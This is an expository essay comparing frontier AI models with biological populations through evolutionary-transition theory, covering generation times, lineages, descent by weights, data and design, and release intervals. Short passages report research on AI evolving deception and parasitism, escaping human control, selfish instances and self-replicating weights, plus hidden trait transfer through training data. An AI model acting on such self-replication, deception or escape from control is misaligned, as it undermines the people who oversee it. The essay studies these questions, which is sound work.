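# Generation time, lineage count and population structure: frontier AI models compared with biological populations

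## Evolutionary transitions and why they are compared with AI

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced separately become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. For example, two free-living microbes became the kind of cell that animals and plants have, single cells became bodies, and solitary insects became colonies. In the last few years, several evolutionary biologists have asked whether AI could take part in another transition, either by merging with people or by evolving in its own right.

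Biologists built their theory of evolutionary transitions on populations with very many members and very many generations. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, come from a handful of companies, have gone through only a few generations and run as millions of identical copies. These differences make the comparison awkward. Some of the theory may still apply to frontier models and some may not, and telling which parts do requires some knowledge of how the theory works.

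### Natural selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which biologists usually call variation, differential reproduction and heredity. Members of a population differ from one another, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents that leave many offspring tend to have offspring that also leave many. While all three principles hold, the population evolves.

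Lewontin pointed out that the list doesn't require a particular mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture as well as genes. It doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. He also described experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy bare RNA molecules in test tubes. When they added a substance that slows copying, the ordinary molecules doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes. Selection can be very fast in calendar time when generations are this short. At those rates, after one hour a single mutant would have about 42,000 times as many descendants as a single ordinary molecule.

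The three principles are not specific to organisms, so selection can also act on genes inside a cell or on whole populations, and selection at one level can oppose selection at another. In one of Lewontin's examples, a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, an abnormal hereditary particle displaces the normal one inside the cell, but cells left with only the abnormal particle die. Selection among particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among organisms favours the normal type. A transition in individuality needs some way of resolving such conflicts in favour of the whole.

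Lewontin was uneasy about how readily his colleagues accepted selection above and below the level of the organism, because they had a great deal of theory and almost no direct evidence. The same concern applies to AI, because it is much easier to describe a system as fitting the three principles than to show that selection is changing it.

### Cells, bodies and colonies

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the subject its modern form in their 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their list of transitions included both new ways of storing and passing on information, such as the genetic code, and new kinds of individual (Szathmáry, 2015, *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*). Only the new kinds of individual matter here, and most of the examples come from three of them.

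All living eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, share a common ancestor. Earlier in that ancestor's lineage, a microbe called an archaeon took in a bacterium whose descendants became mitochondria, the parts of the cell that supply its energy. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimated from 135 families of duplicated genes that this partnership was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago. They dated the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago, some 400 to 500 million years later. They also concluded that the host had become complex long before it took in the bacterium. Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, disputes this, arguing that the bacterium would have exposed the host's genes to damaging forms of oxygen and so sped up their evolution. A method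 that infers time from accumulated change could then make that burst look like a very long history.

Multicellular life arose many times, and the count depends on how multicellularity is defined. *The many roads to and from multicellularity* gives more than 25 origins among eukaryotes if any lasting cluster of cells counts, and 11 if the cells must also signal to one another and the cluster must have heritable traits. *Ancient reproductive modes and criteria of multicellularity* puts the minimum at about 50. The oldest known case is cyanobacteria that grow as chains of cells. These are bacteria rather than eukaryotes, and *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* dates them to between 2.25 and 2.45 billion years ago.

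Insect colonies are much younger. Biologists call a species eusocial when generations overlap, members care for the young together, and only some of them reproduce. Termites evolved eusociality once, around 150 million years ago according to *Hemimetabolous genomes reveal molecular basis of termite eusociality*, though *The Antiquity and Evolutionary History of Social Behavior in Bees* gives 180 to 230 million years for the origin of termites. The group that contains ants, bees and wasps evolved complex societies at least 11 times, according to *Termites, hemimetabolous diploid white ants?*. Ants go back perhaps 115 to 135 million years, and some social bees only about 20 million. Direct evidence of early social life is sometimes very good. In *Sensory evidence for complex communication and advanced sociality in early ants*, Taniguchi, Grimaldi and colleagues (2024) found that ants in 100-million-year-old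 amber had organs on their antennae for detecting alarm scents and recognising nestmates.

### What has to happen in a transition

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, set two conditions for a major transition. The members of a group can no longer reproduce except as part of it, and conflict among them is so slight that the group behaves, for most purposes, like one organism. They divide the transition into two steps. Individuals first form a cooperative group, and the group then becomes an organism as its members specialise, come to depend on one another and coordinate by signals.

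Most cooperative groups never take the second step. West and colleagues exclude slime moulds because their cells can live alone for many generations and some of them exploit the others, although *The many roads to and from multicellularity* includes slime moulds among its 11 strict cases. West and colleagues also exclude human societies, which they think fail both conditions, while Szathmáry keeps societies with language on his list. Biologists who broadly share the theory therefore disagree about whether people have already been through a transition, and this disagreement is relevant to proposals that people are entering one with AI.

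The hardest thing to explain is why an individual would give up reproducing. The standard answer is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton: altruistic help can spread when

rB − C > 0

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipient (both measured in reproductive success) and r is how closely the two are related. This is enough for cooperation, but a transition needs more. Suppose an individual can either help to raise B offspring, to whom it is related by r_h, or have C offspring of its own, to whom it is related by r_o. Helping pays when

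r_h B > r_o C

If the two relatednesses are equal, they cancel, leaving only whether B is larger than C. Every potential helper then does best by doing whatever produces the most offspring overall, so helpers have no conflict of interest. The relatednesses are equal in a clone, where both are 1, and in a family whose parents mate for life, where both are one half. West and colleagues report that obligate multicellularity and obligate eusociality have evolved only under these conditions. They add that a bigger benefit can't make up for lower relatedness, because it can make cooperation worthwhile without removing the conflict.

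Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, accepts this for multicellular bodies but doubts it for insects. He argues that even the offspring of a single monogamous pair had conflicts at the start, chiefly over who would replace the founding queen, and that early colonies had to limit these conflicts.

Kinship cannot explain cooperation between partners of different species. Szathmáry, following the biologist David Queller, calls transitions that unite different species egalitarian and those that unite relatives fraternal. In egalitarian transitions, shared inheritance usually aligns the partners' interests. A clonal bacterium that can pass only from a host to that host's offspring can spread only by helping the host to reproduce. Chance may also make the partners dependent on each other. West and colleagues note that symbionts with small asexual populations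 lose mildly useful genes through drift (random change in how common a variant is). The host may then evolve to perform the lost function, after which neither partner can live without the other.

Selection also has to start acting on whole groups of lower-level units, called collectives. Szathmáry illustrates this with a model of early cells, each holding a few copies of several genes that it needs in balance. A gene that copies itself too fast upsets the balance, and its cell grows poorly. But when a cell divides, its genes are split between the daughters at random, so some daughters get a better mix than the parent had and multiply faster. Selection among cells is effective here because each cell holds few genes compared with the number of cells in the population, no genes migrate between cells, and every cell has a single parent. The model also depends on having many competing cells, since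 chance would affect the outcome much more if there were only a few.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, which are learned numbers, often hundreds of billions or more. Developers start with random weights, feed the model enormous amounts of text, usually with images and computer code, and have it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Weeks or months of this on many thousands of chips produce a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet follow instructions well.

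In further training, developers show the model examples of good answers, then let it produce its own. People or other programs score these answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. One base model can give rise to several finished models this way, and the developers test them and decide which to release. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to copy, while others keep them private and let customers send requests to their servers.

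In both cases, using a model means copying it. A computer or group of computers loads the weights into memory, and this running copy, called an instance, answers requests. When demand rises, the company starts more instances from the same file. Instances can behave differently because they receive different instructions and conversations, but ordinary use doesn't change the weights. When a newer model is ready, the company moves its users to it and eventually shuts down the old one.

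A newer model may be a further-trained copy of the old weights, in which case "offspring" is a fairly natural word for it. The word is more of a stretch if the model starts from fresh random weights and reuses only the data, methods and design. Human engineers have done most of this retraining so far. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes a shift at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers towards systems that revise their own prompts, memory and even weights.

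### Two proposals about AI

In 2023, the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey raised the possibility of a joint human and AI individual in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Hochberg argued that as people and AI come to depend on each other, selection could begin to act on the two together. They take the eukaryotic cell as their model. The article's opening, which Bownds (2025) reproduced in a blog post of the same title, describes an imagined AI system that spreads through human institutions and adjusts to them without copying itself. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs Rainey and Hochberg see: AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, people train the systems that then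 shape their behaviour, and doing without those systems is getting harder. In the merged individual, people might supply reproduction and energy while AI handles information.

They call the idea speculative. One difficulty, given the conditions above, is that dependence can grow a long way without anything reproducing as a unit. Rainey (2026) grants this point in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, which sets out three routes to such a merger. He writes that developers retrain and update today's large language models, but that the models persist without reproducing independently and there are no lineages of human–AI pairs for selection to act on.

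In a 2026 article, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Szathmáry (the co-author of the 1995 book) discuss "evolvable AI", systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the goals and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people gradually lose control. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in the ecosystem scenario, because simple digital organisms already evolve these behaviors.

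Müller, Steels and Szathmáry don't regard breeding as safe either. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers bred animals for traits that left human control intact, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, the trait most likely to help it escape control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks the three overstate how near the danger is, which they deny in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the breeder and ecosystem distinction useful but want measurable thresholds for when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

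### Where the numbers differ

The most obvious difference is time. The eukaryotic partnership had hundreds of millions of years to evolve before the last common ancestor of living eukaryotes, while OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018.

Comparing years can mislead, though, because selection acts over generations. If a termite colony took ten years to produce daughter colonies, there would be 15 million generations of colonies in 150 million years. A microbe that divided once a day would go through about 146 billion generations in 400 million years. If a generation of AI is the step from one release to its successor, the GPT line has had a handful of major ones. Each of those steps may involve far more change than one microbial division, so the number of generations alone isn't enough to determine how much evolution has taken place.

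Frontier AI models also have few lineages, or lines of models linked by descent. Biologists have named more than 14,000 living species of ants, according to *Insights into Ant Phylogeny from Mitogenomic Sampling Across All Extant Subfamilies*, and each species contains many colonies. Only a few companies build frontier models, and most have one main line or a few. If one company fails or changes direction, a sizeable part of the population disappears or changes too.

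AI models run in large numbers of copies, but their effective population size, which measures how exposed a population is to chance, could be tiny by comparison. In a population of bacteria, nearly every cell can mutate and leave descendants. A million instances of one model, however, share the same weights, and hardly any of them contributes anything to the next model.

People select AI models, whereas nobody picks which termite colonies survive. Executives choose which models to release, customers choose which to use, engineers choose which to build on, and regulators can forbid some of them. Unlike natural selection, these people can look ahead, but they can also be slow or care about things that have little to do with the model. For example, a company may drop a line of models because it costs too much to run.

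## Individuals, parents and lineages among AI models

Measuring the size of a population of AI models, or how fast it evolves, requires deciding what counts as a member. Candidates include a running instance, a checkpoint (a copy of the weights that engineers save partway through training), a released model, a family of models under one brand name, and the company that develops them. The choice greatly affects the count, because one company may run millions of instances of a single model.

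Natural selection can act only on things that have parents and whose differences from others of their kind tend to pass to their offspring. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2009) starts with the everyday idea that parents are particular individuals who are the main cause of a new individual of the same kind. He then relaxes this definition because plants, corals and viruses do not fit it neatly, each for different reasons.

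### Five candidates

Instances of a model look at first like the trunks of an aspen grove. Hundreds of trunks can grow from one root system, and some botanists count the whole grove as one individual, so they treat a new trunk as growth rather than reproduction. Godfrey-Smith doesn't accept this as a general rule, because bacteria that divide without mutating have still reproduced, and strawberry plants grown from runners can evolve if they differ and pass those differences on to further plants.

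Instances fail as parents for another reason: they all start from one stored file, and none produces the next. The developer may train a later model on some of their conversations, but it pools them with so many others that hardly anything particular to one instance survives. An AI agent that copied its own weight file to another computer would be a parent. However, Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that such a model still wouldn't evolve, because perfect copies provide no variation for selection to act on.

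Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, treat the instance as the individual. They define an instance as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model, and a lineage as all instances that share a heritable way of behaving. These definitions suit their question of how lineages gain or lose computing power when people reward helpful AI and a fault can hit every copy at once. But all heritable differences lie between lineages, so extra copies make a lineage bigger without adding new variants for selection to act on.

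The choice of unit can also change a prediction. Suppose good and bad cycles of training and deployment are equally likely. A selfish instance leaves 3 successors in a good cycle and 0.2 in a bad one, while a helpful instance leaves 1 in either. Over one good and one bad cycle, an all-selfish lineage shrinks to 0.6 of its size and an all-helpful one stays the same size. If instances choose independently and half choose each behaviour, the lineage doubles in the good cycle and then shrinks to 0.6 of that in the bad one, so it grows by 20% overall. But if a single coin toss sets every instance's behaviour in each cycle, the lineage shrinks in the long run. Lo and Zhao's main result, that selection can favour a mixture of helpful and selfish behaviour, relies on independent choices. They think this assumption is most natural for copies that a company deploys separately. A flaw in the shared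 weights could undermine it even in that case.

Each checkpoint descends from the one before it and inherits nearly everything. Most training runs form a single line, though, in which each checkpoint replaces the last, and this is more like an organism growing up than a population reproducing. A checkpoint becomes a parent when engineers branch from it. In one of Hintze's experiments, a single run produced a series of models because he branched from it at several points between 25 million and 2 billion tokens (word fragments) of training and finished each branch separately.

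Released models pass both tests more easily. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes a family tree on Hugging Face, a website where people share models, that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 147 models across five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct offspring, but thirteen are only compressed versions, and just two of the eighteen have offspring of their own. Across the site, models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did. The study compared licences, languages, tasks and other details from the models' web pages rather than their weights, so some of the resemblance may be in how the models are described rather than in the models themselves.

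A model family, such as Alibaba's Qwen3, is a group of models. Godfrey-Smith asks whether a buffalo herd that grows and splits has reproduced, or whether only the buffalo have. The same question applies to model families, which developers build one model at a time.

Developers also have lasting differences, such as their methods and priorities, but they hardly ever reproduce. The closest equivalent is a spin-off, such as Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich class empires and societies as marginal cases of natural selection, because some grow faster than others without clearly reproducing. AI companies seem to fit the same category.

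For most purposes, the best unit is the trained model, meaning one finished set of weights, whether or not anyone outside the company uses it.

### Three channels of descent

A trained model can inherit from earlier models through its weights, its training data or its design, and it may have different parents for each.

The most straightforward kind of descent is by weights, through further training, which engineers call fine-tuning. Nvidia made OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, a mathematics model, by fine-tuning Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) includes it among Llama's descendants. The child keeps much of what the parent had, including its weaknesses. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that malicious prompts designed against a base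 model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed against unrelated models. In the paper's own tests, children also kept their parent's improved fit to its training examples. This trace identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with at most about 17% by guessing. Engineers can also merge the weights of several models, so a model may have more than one parent by weights.

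In descent by data, a new model learns from an earlier model's output. Developers call this distillation when they do it deliberately to transfer abilities. Hintze notes that the smallest Qwen3 chat model learned from larger members of its family by distillation. Descent by data also happens by accident, when model-written text ends up on the web and then in later training sets.

Training data can carry unexpected traits from one model to another. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model, the student, trained only on those numbers and sometimes came to favor cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model, but the 2026 paper's title attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that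 trains a small add-on to the weights. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), the student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so inheritance by data can be inexact. The students in Cloud and colleagues' experiment were already trained models, so they also had parents by weights.

In descent by design, a model inherits another model's code, architecture (how the parts of the network fit together) and training recipe. In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) built small models based on the architecture of microgpt, a tiny model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in February 2026. Dalla Riva rewrote the design in another programming language and trained the models on texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Because their weights came from this training,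 the models descend from microgpt by design only.

Model designs spread easily between AI companies, which read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. In the most typical cases of Darwinian evolution, traits pass from a few parents down a branching tree. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more AI developers borrow from each other, the more tangled the lineages become and the less natural selection can explain.

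### Flagships that start from random weights

A new flagship that starts from random weights has no parent by weights, but it has parents by design, because engineers reuse architecture, code and methods that worked before. It also has parents by data, to the extent that earlier models wrote, filtered or graded its training material.

One of Hintze's experiments shows how much can pass through these two channels alone. He built a network with the architecture of the smallest Qwen3 base model but random weights, and trained it to match that parent's predictions on text the parent had written. After 2 billion tokens, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. Both the model and the training budget were tiny; the parent had trained on about 36 trillion tokens. Developers of flagship models have far larger training budgets and don't depend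 on one parent's output, so their model can surpass its predecessor, which makes it harder to tell which abilities it inherited.

Some philosophers would hesitate to call this reproduction. James Griesemer holds that offspring must be made from parts of their parents. Godfrey-Smith replies that retroviruses such as HIV evolve even though the infected cell makes all the material of each new virus particle. He calls such cases formal reproduction. In *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?*, Babcock (2019) similarly argues that yeast genomes that biologists assemble from manufactured chemicals belong to the lineage of the yeast they copy.

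These arguments apply only partly to AI. Copying a file also moves no matter from parent to child, so if reproduction required shared matter, even fine-tuning wouldn't count. But a synthetic yeast genome can have the same sequence as the original, whereas a new flagship model's weights are a different set of numbers from its predecessor's. The new model shares a plan and some of its training with its predecessor. Any claim about its lineage should therefore specify the channel of inheritance, such as weights, plan or training.

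### Reproduction by outside machinery

Godfrey-Smith also classifies reproducers by what carries out their reproduction, and *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* summarises the scheme. A simple reproducer, such as a bacterium, can reproduce by itself and has no parts that can reproduce themselves. A collective reproducer, such as an animal, is made of parts that can reproduce themselves. A scaffolded reproducer, such as a gene or a virus, relies on machinery outside itself to reproduce.

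Frontier models are scaffolded reproducers that depend on data centres, training software and a large staff. Hintze compares some tiny language models that he bred to viruses. Each model produced a short program, which the surrounding software ran to train a successor. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 offspring programs were exact copies, and all the rest had fatal errors. Hintze then added a long comment to the program, text that is copied but not executed. When a harmless error appeared in the comment, all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

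Five of the nine flagship models that Hintze tested could write a working program of this kind. Writing such a program is very different from a flagship reproducing itself, which he considers technically and economically infeasible for now if the parent has to teach its offspring.

Models could take part in an evolutionary transition even though they depend on a scaffold. Genes depend on one too, and biologists routinely treat them as units that cooperate or compete. But this dependence gives a lot of power to whoever runs the scaffold. A developer can decline to train a successor, whereas a virus often multiplies in cells that would do better without it.

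### When trained models form an evolving population

Dalla Riva gives four conditions under which whole trained models count as a Darwinian population:

- Descendants inherit substantial structure from their parents, such as weights, architecture, data or training recipe.
- Lineages differ because of changes that they inherit.
- The better a model does in use, the more likely people are to keep it, copy it or build on it.
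- Success depends on how the whole model performs across its range of tasks.

Frontier models clearly inherit structure and vary. Success in use also makes a model more likely to have descendants, but the two are only weakly linked, because a company usually bases its next flagship on its own last one even when a competitor's is better. Users mostly judge whole models, though price and convenience also matter.

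These conditions only make selection possible. To predict its course with the standard equations of population genetics, Dalla Riva needs stricter assumptions. Weights must stay fixed while a model is in use. A model's fitness must depend only on its own performance, not on its competitors, and its chance of becoming a parent must be proportional to its fitness. Apart from mutations, offspring must inherit their parent's distinctions between states of the world. Each generation must depend only on the one before it, and the tasks that people want done must stay roughly the same.

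Frontier models reliably meet only one of these conditions, which is that their weights are fixed. A leading model can become obsolete within months because its rivals have improved. Engineers choose a model's parents deliberately, and a flagship model trained from random weights can't directly copy the distinctions its predecessor learned. Developers can also return to an old checkpoint or revive an idea that failed two years earlier. The tasks also keep changing, as people give AI longer and more complicated jobs.

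Dalla Riva doesn't regard every departure from the theory's assumptions as serious. Borrowing between companies and deliberate engineering may only speed up the search for the same target. The theory runs into problems if the target itself changes, which happens when tasks change quickly, success depends heavily on competitors, or engineers change their goals. All three seem common at the frontier, and Dalla Riva considers the assumptions more plausible for small laboratory populations than for commercial markets.

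One such population did evolve much as the theory predicts. The inherited trait was a setting in the training recipe, the share of code in the training text that kept its brackets. Dalla Riva favoured models that assigned higher probability to correctly bracketed code than to scrambled code. Over 25 generations the average setting rose from 0.47 to 0.89, which shows that selection can act on a recipe as well as on weights.

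### Unreleased models

Dalla Riva's definition of a population includes lineages still in development. Before releasing a frontier model, engineers train small pilot models to test data and architectures, save many checkpoints and fine-tune several versions of the final candidate, then discard most of these. Companies don't publish totals, but since each public flagship has many such relatives, unreleased models almost certainly outnumber released ones.

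Much of the selection among frontier models probably happens before release. Public records mainly show the models that were released, so one release can look like the direct parent of the next when several unreleased models came between them. To reconstruct a family tree, Ogawa and colleagues have to assume no intermediate models are unobserved. That is reasonable for the trees they built themselves, but it would be risky for a company's private lineage.

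Discarded models can have descendants too. Engineers may delete a pilot model's weights but still use its results to choose the training recipe for the next flagship, or train the flagship on text the pilot generated.

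## Counting generations instead of years

Most organisms have offspring at several different ages, so a generation has no single length. Biologists use an average instead: a population's generation time is the mean age of parents at the birth of their offspring. They calculate it from a life table, which gives two numbers for every age x. One is l(x), the share of newborns that survive to that age, and the other is m(x), the average number of offspring a survivor has at that age. Then

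T = Σ x l(x) m(x) / Σ l(x) m(x)

Suppose all newborns of a species survive to age one and have two offspring each, and half survive to age two and have four each. Each age then contributes two offspring per newborn, and T = (1 × 2 + 2 × 2) / 4 = 1.5 years.

This calculation follows one group of newborns through life and gives 1.5 years. In a growing population, young parents outnumber old ones, so the average parent at any given moment is younger. The example population would multiply by 2.73 every year, and its average parent would be 1.27 years old. Some biologists use a third measure, the time a population takes to multiply by the average number of offspring each newborn leaves, which is 1.38 years here. *Age × stage‐classified demographic analysis* recommends the 1.5-year measure as the best guide to the pace of a life history because it describes an individual over its whole life.

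Biologists usually measure how long a bacterial population takes to double. *Emergent multicellular life cycles in filamentous bacteria owing to density-dependent population dynamics* points out that this doubling time can differ from the generation time, because a population can double through few births and few deaths or through many of both. When a full culture stops growing, it has no doubling time, although its cells may still be dividing and dying.

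### Generation times from bacteria to humans

Biologists usually measure evolutionary change per generation because selection works through reproduction. Suppose the carriers of a variant leave 1% more offspring than everyone else. Leaving chance aside, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by 1% each generation. For the variant to rise from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to grow from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801. This takes ln 9,801 / ln 1.01, or about 924 generations, in any species, so the number of years depends only on the generation time.

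| Organism | Typical generation time | Time for the variant to spread |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* bacteria in rich broth | 20 minutes | 13 days |
| Brewer's yeast in a rich medium | 90 minutes | 58 days |
| Fruit flies at 25 °C | 2 weeks | 35 years |
| Humans | 20 to 30 years | 18,000 to 28,000 years |

The microbes' generation times are close to the shortest possible. Wild bacteria are short of food most of the time and divide much more slowly, so any estimate of how many generations they went through in the distant past depends on a guess about how fast they divided.

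### Generations before a major transition

The oldest widely accepted traces of life are about 3.5 billion years old. Kay and colleagues date the mitochondrial partnership to about 2.2 billion years ago, which is 1.3 billion years later. In that time, the ancestral microbes would have gone through 475 billion generations if they divided once a day, or 1.3 billion if they divided once a year.

Insects have existed for at least 400 million years, and by one of the estimates given earlier, termites evolved from solitary cockroaches into eusocial insects about 150 million years ago. If their insect ancestors had between one generation every two years and two generations a year, then 125 to 500 million generations passed in the 250 million years between those dates.

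These figures are the number of generations available, which could be far more than a transition needs. A lineage might spend nearly all that time in conditions where living in groups gives no advantage, then change quickly once it does. It is hard to tell from fossils how long each period lasted, but researchers can separate the two in an experiment because they decide when the advantage begins.

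### Groups that evolved in the laboratory

The best-known experiments use yeast. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), William Ratcliff and colleagues grew ten populations of single-celled brewer's yeast in test tubes. Every day they let the tubes stand, then transferred to fresh medium only the yeast that had sunk to the bottom. Clusters of cells sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days branching clusters, which the researchers called snowflakes, had taken over all ten populations.

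According to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*, snowflakes can evolve much sooner than that, in as little as seven days, because one mutation is enough. The mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, so new cells stay attached to their mothers. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* measured four to five generations a day under this kind of selection, so seven days is about 30 generations.

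The clusters also reproduce. As a snowflake grows, its cells press against one another until a branch breaks off and becomes a new snowflake. All the cells in that branch descend from the one at its base, so they are almost always a clone. The cluster's shape therefore keeps genetic conflict low, as a transition requires, even before the yeast has evolved any defence against cheats.

*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* repeated the procedure with a dairy yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, which split from brewer's yeast about 100 million years ago. The researchers gave ten populations seven minutes to settle each day and kept the bottom 6.7% of the liquid. Clusters evolved in all ten by the tenth day, after about 70 generations. The starting strain already clumped very slightly, which may have helped.

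One reason for the speed is that selection is strong and direct. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* describes daily settling as a way to select on size itself, across about 400,000 clusters in the ancestral strain, and says it isn't meant to copy any particular natural environment. The experiments therefore give a rough lower limit on how many generations the first step needs.

Later steps have taken longer. Ratcliff's group has kept its yeast evolving for years, and *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag et al., 2023) covers the first 600 daily rounds, about 3,000 generations. In populations that couldn't use oxygen, the clusters became about 20,000 times larger, making them visible to the naked eye, and about 10,000 times tougher. Clusters in populations that could use oxygen stayed microscopic. Even the large clusters were far simpler than animals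 or plants, which have tissues and separate reproductive cells.

Predators can have the same effect as settling, though less reliably. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, researchers kept single-celled green algae with a predator for 50 weeks, or about 750 generations. Simple multicellular forms evolved in two of five populations and in none of the controls, and they remained multicellular through four years without predators. *The evolution of convex trade-offs enables the transition towards multicellularity* describes an experiment that exposed ten lines of the alga *Chlamydomonas* to rotifers, tiny animals that eat it. Within 500 generations, the algae had evolved heritable cell groups and a new trade-off between surviving and reproducing. In theory, this kind of trade-off favours having some cells specialise in survival and others in reproduction.

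These are all counts of cell generations. A transition also needs selection among groups. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* notes that this selection is slower and that its pace depends on how often groups are born and die.

Katrin Hammerschmidt, Paul Rainey and colleagues counted time this way in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), a study of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of clonal multicellular life cycles* explains that in still broth, these bacteria evolve a glue that holds them together in a mat at the surface, where they get oxygen that the cells below do not. But mutants soon arise that save the energy of making glue and still get the oxygen. When these mutants, called cheats, become too common, the mat collapses.

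The researchers compared two ways for a mat to reproduce. In one, they used the cheats as seeds. Each mat produced cheats, which then had to produce a new mat, much as an animal produces eggs that grow into new animals. In the other, they discarded the cheats and started each new mat from glue-making cells. When a mat failed to reproduce, descendants of a successful one replaced it. After ten generations of mats, the lines that used cheats as seeds had become better at producing new mats, even though their individual cells had become worse at growing. One line had evolved a genetic switch between the two types of cell. Nothing comparable happened in the lines without cheats.

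Hammerschmidt and her colleagues called this fitness decoupling, meaning that the group's success no longer matched that of its cells. She and Rainey later helped to qualify the idea in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, 2022), which argued that the two can't really diverge if biologists measure both over the same period. A cell that divides slowly this week may still have more descendants at the end of the mat's whole life cycle than a cell that divides fast. Counting cells over one length of time and groups over another can therefore create an apparent conflict between the two levels.

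Ten generations is very few, but each one contained many rounds of cell division, with new mutations in every round, and the researchers caused the mats' births and deaths. The experiment shows how fast groups can adapt once something makes them reproduce, but not how long group reproduction takes to arise unaided.

### Intervals between frontier releases

For AI, the simplest definition of a generation is the step from one flagship release to the next. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists when developers got access to each model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*) and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) cover its two top lines, Opus and Fable, up to September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026)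 adds the latest Fable. The Gemini dates come from Google (2026) and, for Gemini 4 Carbon, from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

| Line | Releases | Mean interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | GPT-5 (7 Aug 2025), 5.1 (13 Nov), 5.2 (11 Dec), 5.4 (5 Mar 2026), 5.5 (24 Apr), 5.6 (9 Jul), 6 Astra (3 Sep), 6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 67 days |
| Anthropic Opus | Opus 4.1 (5 Aug 2025), 4.5 (24 Nov), 4.6 (5 Feb 2026), 4.7 (16 Apr), 4.8 (28 May), 5 (24 Jul), 5.5 (22 Sep) | 69 days |
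| Anthropic Fable | Fable 5 (9 Jun 2026), 5.1 (1 Sep), 5.2 (9 Nov) | 77 days |
| Google Gemini | 2.5 Pro (17 Jun 2025), 3 Pro (18 Nov), 3.1 Pro (19 Feb 2026), 3.5 Flash (19 May), 3.6 Flash (21 Jul), 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), 3.8 Flash (2 Sep), 4 Carbon (10 Nov) | 73 days |

The averages are surprisingly close, though single intervals range from 20 to 154 days. The averages also depend on which models the table includes. It lists one model per version number and leaves out smaller versions and specialised models, so it omits GPT-5.3, which was released as a coding model and a chat model. Google's dates mix previews with finished products, and four of its eight models belong to Flash, its faster and cheaper line. Without Flash, Google's average interval would be more than four months.

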